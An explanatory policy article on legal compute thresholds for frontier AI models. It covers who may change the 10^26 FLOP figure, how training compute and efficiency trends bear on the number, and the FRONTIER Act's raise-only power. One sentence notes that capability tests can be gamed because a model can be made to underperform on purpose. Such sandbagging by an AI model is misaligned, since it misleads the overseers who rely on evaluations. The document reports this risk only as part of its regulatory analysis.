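# Bounded and one-way power to change AI compute thresholds

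## What a compute threshold does and who may change it

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies to an AI model or its developer. General-purpose models above the threshold count as frontier models under the law, and their developers take on duties that would make little sense for ordinary software, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Any fixed threshold will fit the technology less well over time, so the law's drafters must also decide who may change it: the legislature alone, an agency with full discretion, or an agency that may change it only within limits.

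### Training compute and the number 10^26

During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers as it goes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform in the process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines as an operation on numbers that a computer stores as a fixed-length integer scaled by a power of a fixed base (much like scientific notation). FLOP measures a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares it to the distance a car has traveled.

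10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 began to do arithmetic noticeably better than chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

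Legislators use compute thresholds to reach AI models that could do serious harm. Training compute is a rough proxy for that potential, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the total before training starts and so learn early whether the law will apply, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards. A high threshold also keeps academic labs and small companies out of the law's reach, because training runs above it cost millions of dollars. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using the threshold as a filter, where crossing it triggers a closer look, such as a report or an evaluation, but does not establish that the model is dangerous.

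The weakness of a law based on a compute threshold is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that nested proxies are especially likely to diverge from their original purpose.

Two laws can also set the same number but include different computing in the total. Published estimates of training compute usually include only the final pre-training run, the long pass over general data that produces the base model. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Union's AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. If an agency may not change the number but may redefine what counts toward it, the agency can add a new category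 of computing and get the same effect as lowering the threshold.

### Which way is stricter

Raising the threshold means the law covers fewer models, and lowering it means the law covers more. This is easy to get backwards because "raising the bar" sounds like making a rule tougher.

Suppose three developers each train a model, using 3 × 10^25, 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the two larger models. If an agency raises the threshold to 5 × 10^26, the law covers only the largest. If it lowers the threshold to 10^25, the law covers all three.

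### Capture, overreach and obsolescence

Every way of allocating the power to change the number runs into at least one of three dangers.

Capture occurs when an agency uses its power to benefit the firms it regulates instead of to serve the law's purpose. For example, a developer planning a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid publishing its safety tests by persuading the agency to raise the threshold to 10^27, even though nobody has shown that models of that size are harmless. Capture can also lower the threshold, because a large developer with a compliance department may welcome a change that imposes the same paperwork on a smaller rival.

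An agency overreaches when it extends the law to models or firms that the legislature did not mean to cover. For example, an agency that administers a statute on mass-casualty risks might lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 and so require a university group with a translation model to write a catastrophe plan.

A fixed threshold becomes obsolete when it no longer picks out the models the law was written for, which can happen without anyone misbehaving. The law may then cover too many models or too few. As training runs grow, the 10^26 threshold will cover models that nobody regards as exceptional; Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. A developer can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, to get much of the large model's behavior for a fraction of the compute. A distilled model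 that could help someone build a biological weapon might then fall below the threshold and outside the law.

If only the legislature can change a compute threshold, the agency cannot misuse the power to change it, but the threshold becomes outdated. An agency with full discretion to change the threshold can keep it current, but can also misuse that power. Existing legal texts include examples of both arrangements.

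### California: the legislature keeps the number

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and its duties are already in effect, as the National Law Review reports. The statute sets the compute threshold at 10^26 and gives no agency the power to change it. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue) and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update them.

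The act requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to match a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. The department must hear from industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a deadline of June 1, 2026, for public input. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, gives January 1, 2027, as the report's first due date.

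An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's analysis of that July draft, describes a threshold fixed at 10^26 only until January 1, 2027. From then on, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, including the compute threshold in that definition. If the Attorney General adopted no new definition, the old one would have continued.

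The draft power did have one firm limit to guard against overreach, written in words rather than as a number. If the Attorney General concluded that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a proposal and could not bring those developers under the law by itself.

By September the bill had removed the Attorney General's power entirely. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September 11 hearing listed the removal among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave the same reason at the hearing for removing the Attorney General's authority, according to CalMatters' transcript. The considerations drafted for the Attorney General remained almost unchanged, but they now guide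 a recommendation instead of a rule. The Legislature had detailed standards for an agency to follow and still took back the decision, so the objection was probably more to delegation itself than to the wording.

The committee's September analysis acknowledges that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute. It also notes that the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities as well as a new number. These recommendations have no legal effect until the Legislature passes another bill. Legislatures do sometimes revise these definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York replaced its compute-based test for "large" developers with a revenue test in 2026. But the purpose was to match California, and the 10^26 threshold did not change.

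There is a respectable case for this arrangement. *Legal Considerations* acknowledges that agencies can move faster than legislatures and know the subject better, but says that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to some challenges that might lead a court to strike down a regulation. The paper also explains that an agency's definition generally cannot override one the legislature has enacted. If an act sets the threshold at 10^26 and includes no power to change it, the threshold therefore stays at 10^26.

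SB 1047, an earlier and broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold from 2027. To be covered, a newly trained model would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train, a figure fixed in the bill itself. A model trained from scratch for $20 million would therefore have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute threshold.

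### A free hand for the agency

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave the Department of Commerce far more discretion. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, and it instructed the department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis," the technical conditions that would trigger this duty. Until the department acted, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations* observes that the department could change the conditions themselves, while SB 1047 would have let its agency adjust only the value of the compute numbers. Commerce could in principle have replaced compute with another measure. The order let the department raise or lower the threshold, with no floor or ceiling and no waiting period.

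President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A newer order, signed in 2026, again leaves agencies to define a "covered frontier model," but TechTarget describes the scheme built on that definition as voluntary. A president can revoke by order a power that a predecessor created by order, so an agency's authority over the threshold needs a statute if it is to outlast an administration.

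The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted statutes of this kind for legislators to use. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a new federal regulator, and a revised bill (Center for AI Policy, 2025) exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. The model legislation's rulemaking section gives the head of the regulator full power to make rules, including rules that "update or modify" any of the technical thresholds in the bill's definitions. The regulator would have to follow ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which generally means publishing a proposal and taking comments, but could otherwise move a threshold up or down by any amount.

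That choice would matter more under the center's 2025 bill than under Biden's order, because the same discretion grants much more power when the law can stop a product from shipping. The order's compute threshold triggered only reporting, whereas the bill requires developers of frontier systems to get a permit before they deploy. *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the 2024 version, explains that it sorted systems into four levels of concern, with no restrictions on the lowest and permits and countermeasures required for the upper two.

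California's review and the center's clause also give their agencies different goals. The California department must ensure that "frontier model" keeps referring to models at the frontier of development, which suggests raising the threshold as training runs grow. The center's clause directs the regulator to keep protecting against major security risks as algorithms improve, which suggests lowering it. Given the same data, the two agencies could follow their instructions and still move the 10^26 threshold in opposite directions.

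### Four ways to limit the power

A legislature can also delegate only part of the power by restricting the direction, size, or timing of a change. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, restricts direction. Her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an authority to increase the thresholds by rule. In the table, the floor and the ceiling are the lowest and highest numbers the agency may set, and the band is the range between them.

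| Design | What the agency may do | What the limit mainly guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise-only | Increase the number, never reduce it | Overreach | Developers press for an increase; efficient models slip under the line |
| Lower-only | Reduce the number, never increase it | Capture by firms that want to escape the law | The agency reaches too far down; growing training runs bring in ordinary models |
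| Band | Set any number between the floor and the ceiling | Extreme moves in either direction | The right number ends up outside the band |
| Notice-and-wait | Change the number, with effect only after a report to Congress and a fixed period | Changes that nobody outside the agency has examined | Congress does nothing with the time; an urgent change comes late |

A drafter can combine limits on an agency's power to change a compute threshold, for example by letting the agency raise it only up to a ceiling and only after 60 days' notice.

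As of December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model statutes that use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission may amend that figure. Congress has not enacted a frontier-model statute, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

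## Estimating how far, and in which direction, the number must move

Where a compute threshold should stand in five years depends on what the legislature wants it to track. If the law is meant to cover the largest training runs of the day, whatever the resulting models can do, the threshold has to rise, because developers use more compute every year. But developers also need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability, so the threshold has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to talk a novice through making a pathogen.

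Either aim can be described as "keeping the number up to date," and the EU AI Act contains some of both. The act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, read this as a reference to a moving frontier, which would raise the 10^25 threshold. But the act also requires the European Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements when amending the threshold, and those are the main reason to lower it.

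Heim and Koessler give other reasons for moving a threshold. Regulators should raise it if they learn that the models just above it are harmless. Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49% a year, so in five years a 10^26 run would cost about a seventh of what it does now, and many more developers could afford one. The law would then burden more developers, but a 10^26 model would be no less dangerous, so an agency that raised the threshold to reduce paperwork would be accepting more risk. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, because it can fall more slowly, or stay where it is, if society gets better at coping with what a given model can do.

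### The two formulas

Call today's threshold T0 and the number of years t. If the compute in the largest training runs multiplies by g each year, a threshold that keeps its place relative to them becomes

T0 × g^t

If the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks by a factor of e each year (e for efficiency, not the mathematical constant), a threshold that stays on that capability becomes

T0 ÷ e^t

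Errors in the estimated rates compound each year. If an agency believes g is 5 when it is really 2.5, its estimate will be off by a factor of 2 after one year and by a factor of 32 after five.

### How fast the largest training runs grow

Of the two rates, g is much better measured. Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from what the developer discloses, such as the model's size and the amount of data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. If the developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

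Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same rate and calculates that, if this rate holds, developers could train models in 2030 with about 3,000 times today's compute.

Training compute may not keep growing at this rate. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, which have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. Without that contribution, fivefold annual growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading labs have outpaced it by taking a larger share of the world's compute,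 and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that their growth could slow once that share is large.

The largest publicly known training run has also barely grown. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, up from 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up isn't over, although headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people, seemed to confirm this a few months later. Some of the apparent stall may be because developers disclose less.

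Even so, frontier models have already passed the American threshold of 10^26. In 2024, Heim and Koessler classed it as above the frontier, meaning it would cover only the next generation of models, but Grok 4's training compute is five times the threshold.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Estimates of e are less reliable. They require knowing how capable each model is, how much compute went into it and when it came out. Developers often keep the compute secret, and models improve so quickly that any one test soon stops distinguishing between them.

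Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided the testing problem by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k is how much capability rises with log F and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

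The factor of 6 a year is uncertain because k is based on three families of four models each. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

Several other estimates are close to a factor of 3 a year. An earlier paper by Ho and others looked only at pre-training, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead starts from the price of running models. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. The estimate drops to about 3-fold when it includes only open models, to remove the effects of competition, and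 divides out the falling price of hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4 in 2025, in a remark quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each level of capability, the paper picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and draws a line through those. For 2023 to 2025, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. This method is probably the closest match to what a capability-following threshold needs, because the law would have to reach the model that gained the dangerous ability with the least compute, rather than the typical one. The method is noisy, though, since each line passes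 through only a handful of models. The paper forecasts a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The author adds that his guess might vary from day to day for arbitrary reasons.

There may be no single e, because the gain in efficiency may depend on the scale of training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations, and added published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested. Together these explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas Ho's earlier paper had found a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. They argue that most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. Epoch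 AI reads their experiments as showing that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

Those experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, so the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the savings developers achieve in their largest runs won't fully carry over to small ones, so a threshold that follows a fixed capability should fall more slowly the lower it gets.

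### Three and five years out

The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and holds each rate constant.

| What the threshold follows | Yearly change | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, if they grow only as fast as new chip capacity (Epoch AI) | × 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^28 |
| Largest runs, low end (Epoch AI) | × 4 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^29 |
| Largest runs, central estimate (Epoch AI) | × 5 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^29 |
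| Fixed capability, low end (Epoch AI) | ÷ 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Fixed capability, from prices (*The Price of Progress*) | ÷ 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Fixed capability, from benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | ÷ 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Fixed capability, best guess (Epoch AI) | ÷ 10 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^21 |

With g = 5 and e = 10, the two aims are a factor of 125,000 apart after three years and about 300 million apart after five. Even the slowest pair of rates in the table, 2.5 and 2, puts them a factor of about 3,000 apart after five years, too far for a legal band of ordinary width to cover both. So the choice of aim matters far more than the exact rates. The rates still matter for procedure, since a change that takes a year to come into force is out of date by a factor of 5 or 10 when it does.

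The bottom row is hard to accept as it stands. A single chip running at 10^15 operations per second would perform 10^21 operations in under twelve days, and an agency could hardly keep track of everyone able to do that. Efficiency gains may well slow down before then, for the reason Gundlach and colleagues give. If they don't, the exact value of a compute threshold will matter less than whether thresholds can work at all. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers thresholds as a way to prohibit dangerous training, a much stronger use than triggering a reporting duty. He argues that a government must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. But he also expects the approach to become unworkable at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

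### How many models the threshold covers

A legislature may care less about either rate than about how many models its agency has to supervise. Epoch AI's named list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only two of them, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative. Some of the best-known models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether another 22 models were over 10^25.

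Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend the count. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning project that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models (30% from 2027) and divide that share among model sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell inside their 90% ranges. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, then samples that year's other models from the historical spread of sizes below it.

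| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning (90% range) | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning (90% range) | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |

The two forecasts roughly agree for the end of 2026 and then diverge. Epoch AI's scenarios differ even more from one another, ranging from 10 to 80 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and from 61 to 528 by 2030, depending mostly on how much investors spend and how many developers keep up. Both forecasts are probably too low, because they count only notable models, such as those with many users, a very expensive training run or a record score. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so a statute that treats each release as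 a new model would cover more.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90% range in any year is wide (roughly 6 to 35). The steady median would suit an agency with a fixed budget, but one developer could move the threshold for everyone. A single run of 10^28 FLOP would put the threshold at 10^27 and release every developer below it from the law, even though their models would be no safer than before.

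### What training compute no longer captures

The formulas depend on training compute tracking capability reasonably well, which it has done less and less since late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. That would put GPT-5 near 10^26 FLOP. One of the most capable models in the world at the time may have been almost exactly at the American threshold, where a small disagreement about which compute to count decides whether the law applies.

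Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the developer rewards good answers. OpenAI used it to make o1, released in September 2024, reason at length before replying. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that o1 did significantly better than any other frontier model, particularly in math and coding. The far smaller o1-mini, which they think almost certainly fell outside the compute threshold in California's SB 1047, also beat many frontier models at coding and math. Training after the main pre-training run used to take about 1% of the total compute, and by 2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. California's definition counts each of those later operations the same as a pre-training operation, though an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more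 capability.

A reasoning model also does better the longer it works on a question. The developer or user supplies the extra compute after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it, and the same model can be more dangerous when someone can pay to run it for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative" training compute can be read to cover this. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier once scale stops being the main route to it, so regulators would lose the short list of firms they now rely on. Barnett offers some reassurance by suggesting that, if a model needs a great deal of this compute to become dangerous, perhaps only large data centers can supply it, and a government can watch those.

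Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability, because the small model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the large model that supplied much of its capability. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data because such models distort this relationship. A drafter can't exclude them, because the law may need to cover them.

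Distillation passes on abilities that a larger model already has, but doesn't by itself produce new ones. The first model with a new dangerous ability is therefore still likely to be a large one, followed by distilled models trained with less compute. A threshold near the frontier can give the government early warning of the ability even if it misses most of the models that later have it.

### Covering companies instead

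Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that updating the threshold will not fix it. Even a diligent, expert agency, they argue, would be adjusting a proxy that gets steadily worse. It would also have to keep deciding what counts as training and which models the law covers. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all of its use count as training? If a covered model discovers a far more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built on that design? Different states could answer differently, and developers would have reason to choose whichever accounting keeps them just under the threshold.

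They propose that the law apply to companies. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can keep track of the leading companies more easily than they can keep track of training methods, which change faster. A company-wide law can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithmic secret, an insider who sabotages safety systems, or dozens of small models working together.

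A dollar threshold goes out of date too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, close to the rate for training compute. Most companies already over the threshold will stay over it, so the drift does less harm than it would with a threshold for models, but as budgets grow, more newcomers will cross $1 billion while still far from the frontier. A spending test also misses a firm that distills a dangerous model for a few million dollars, however capable that model is.

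Those who would keep compute thresholds want them only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would use test results, not the compute figure, to help determine which safeguards a model above the threshold needs. They add that compute is hard to cheat on, and that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Capability tests would make a worse filter because nobody can run them before a model exists, small changes in wording alter the results, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would give developers a reason not to look for them.

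Some of the 2024 defense is out of date. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute because the later stages used so little, which is no longer a safe assumption. They also suggested that regulators might leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements after pre-training. Epoch AI's best guess is that overall efficiency improves by that much in a year. Setting the threshold too high is also a more serious mistake than setting it too low. If it is too low, developers lose time and money testing some models that turn out to be harmless. If it is too high, nobody has to test the models that fall below it, so the mistake may go unnoticed until one of them does harm.

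The two positions can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves mention a law that is triggered by a model's properties but covers the developer's risky activities as a whole. Under such a law, a company with one model above 10^26 FLOP would also have to manage the risks from its smaller models, including any it had distilled, so the exact threshold would matter less.

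## Giving the agency power only to raise the threshold

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The threshold is set at the usual 10^26 operations. The bill has a test for models and tests for companies, but it covers a company only if the company trains a large enough model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

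### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The dollar figures are totals for the preceding 36 months and include a developer's affiliates. Developers in a higher tier must also meet all the requirements for the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
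| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

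The compute threshold matters more than the dollar figures because every tier depends on it. Suppose a company has spent $12 billion on AI and its largest model took 8 × 10^26 operations. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, the company would leave all three tiers. If the Under Secretary instead raised the top spending figure to $15 billion, the company would no longer need a licensed verifier but would keep its other duties.

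A developer has to meet both dollar tests to move up a tier. A lab that has spent $3 billion but has nothing to sell therefore stays in the bottom tier. The Under Secretary couldn't fix that, because the power to change the dollar figures is also only a power to raise them.

### The four paragraphs of section 3(f)

Under paragraph (1), the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold, the revenue amounts and the spending amounts. There is no maximum, so a single rule could raise the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^28. The rule would first have to go through notice and comment, the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure.

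The bill leaves the agency little room to effectively lower the threshold by counting more kinds of computing toward it. Like California's statute, the bill itself defines the total as the computing used for the original training run and any later substantial modification. The Under Secretary writes the criteria for a "substantial" modification, but the bill defines that term only for models that are already frontier models, so the criteria probably could not make any other model a frontier model.

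Under paragraph (2), the Under Secretary "shall set each threshold at the level" that best covers the models and developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of developing models, inflation, and the expected effect of the change on "the entities subject to sections 5 and 6."

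That last phrase looks like a mistake. Section 5 covers only very large developers, and section 6 only applies the lower tiers' duties to the upper tiers. Read literally, the clause requires the Under Secretary to consider how a change would affect the biggest companies but not how it would affect a startup with one frontier model. Section 3(f) also refers to lettered subsections of section 2, but the definitions there are numbered. Someone seems to have renumbered the bill without updating these references, and a drafter who borrows the clause should correct them.

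Paragraph (3) requires a review at least every two years. The Under Secretary must "determine whether an increase is warranted" and publish the answer, with reasons, on the Commerce Department's website. Two years is a long interval because, at Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in that time. The Under Secretary also wouldn't have to tell anyone if the threshold had become too high. The bill requires two annual reports to Congress, but one covers safety incidents and the other the market for verification organizations.

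Under paragraph (4), a change takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published, and it affects only obligations that arise from then on. Agencies usually delay a rule to give companies time to prepare for new duties, but an increase only removes duties. Federal procedure ordinarily requires a 30-day delay, and no delay for a rule that relieves a restriction. The longer wait in the FRONTIER Act mainly helps opponents of an increase, who would have six months to sue or to persuade Congress before the law stopped covering any model.

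### A standard the Under Secretary can only half follow

Call the threshold in force T, and call the number that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones T*. An official who could move the threshold in both directions would set it at T*. Under section 3(f), the best the Under Secretary can do is

max(T, T*)

If T is 10^26 and T* is 5 × 10^26, the Under Secretary can raise the threshold to the right level. If T* is instead 10^25, the threshold stays at 10^26, and the law doesn't cover any dangerous models between the two. Raising the threshold can't bring in any developer the act doesn't already cover, although the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the thresholds as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk."

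Algorithmic efficiency, the main reason to lower a threshold, is a strange factor to include in a raise-only clause. The Under Secretary must consider efficiency but can respond only by raising the threshold less or leaving it unchanged.

That restraint still has some value. An increase that exempted a model presenting catastrophic risk would conflict with paragraph (2), and opponents could argue this in court. They would have a harder time arguing that "shall set" requires the Under Secretary to lower the threshold, because paragraph (1) grants only a power to raise it and paragraph (3) provides only for a review of increases.

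The bill's definition of catastrophic risk causes a further problem because it covers only risks from a "frontier model," defined as a model above the threshold. Read literally, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can't present catastrophic risk, however good it is at designing pathogens. Wherever the threshold stands, it will cover every model that presents catastrophic risk in this sense, so the Under Secretary could never find that it was too high. A court would probably look for a reading that gives paragraph (2) some force, but fixing the text would be safer. The bill already defines "foundation model" without a compute figure, and paragraph (2) could refer to catastrophic harm from foundation models.

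It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase. Suppose a rule raises the threshold to 10^27, and tests a year later show that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Returning to 10^26 would lower the number in force, which doesn't sound like an increase. But paragraph (1) lets the Under Secretary increase the number "specified in" the statutory definition, and the definition would still specify 10^26. On this reading, the Under Secretary could later lower the threshold to any number above 10^26.

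The difference matters because estimates of the right threshold are very uncertain. Suppose the right number stays at 10^26 for ten years, and each of five reviews is equally likely to put it three times too high or three times too low. The chance that at least one review overestimates it is 31 in 32, or about 97%. If increases are irreversible, the first overestimate becomes permanent. A drafter who wants mistakes to be reversible should write that the agency may set "any number not lower than 10^26."

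### State law after an increase

When the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold, some models leave federal regulation. Whether states can then regulate them depends on section 9 of the bill, which bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the section targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already on the books.

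Under the bill as introduced, a developer with a model trained on 4 × 10^26 operations has to publish a report on it and notify the government if someone steals its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27, both duties end for that model. The Secretary of Commerce also loses the power to suspend it in an emergency, because section 8 allows emergency orders only against frontier models. California's own threshold would still be 10^26, but section 9 applies to state rules about "an AI model" of any size, so it would apparently still block the state's duties and leave the model under neither federal nor state frontier rules.

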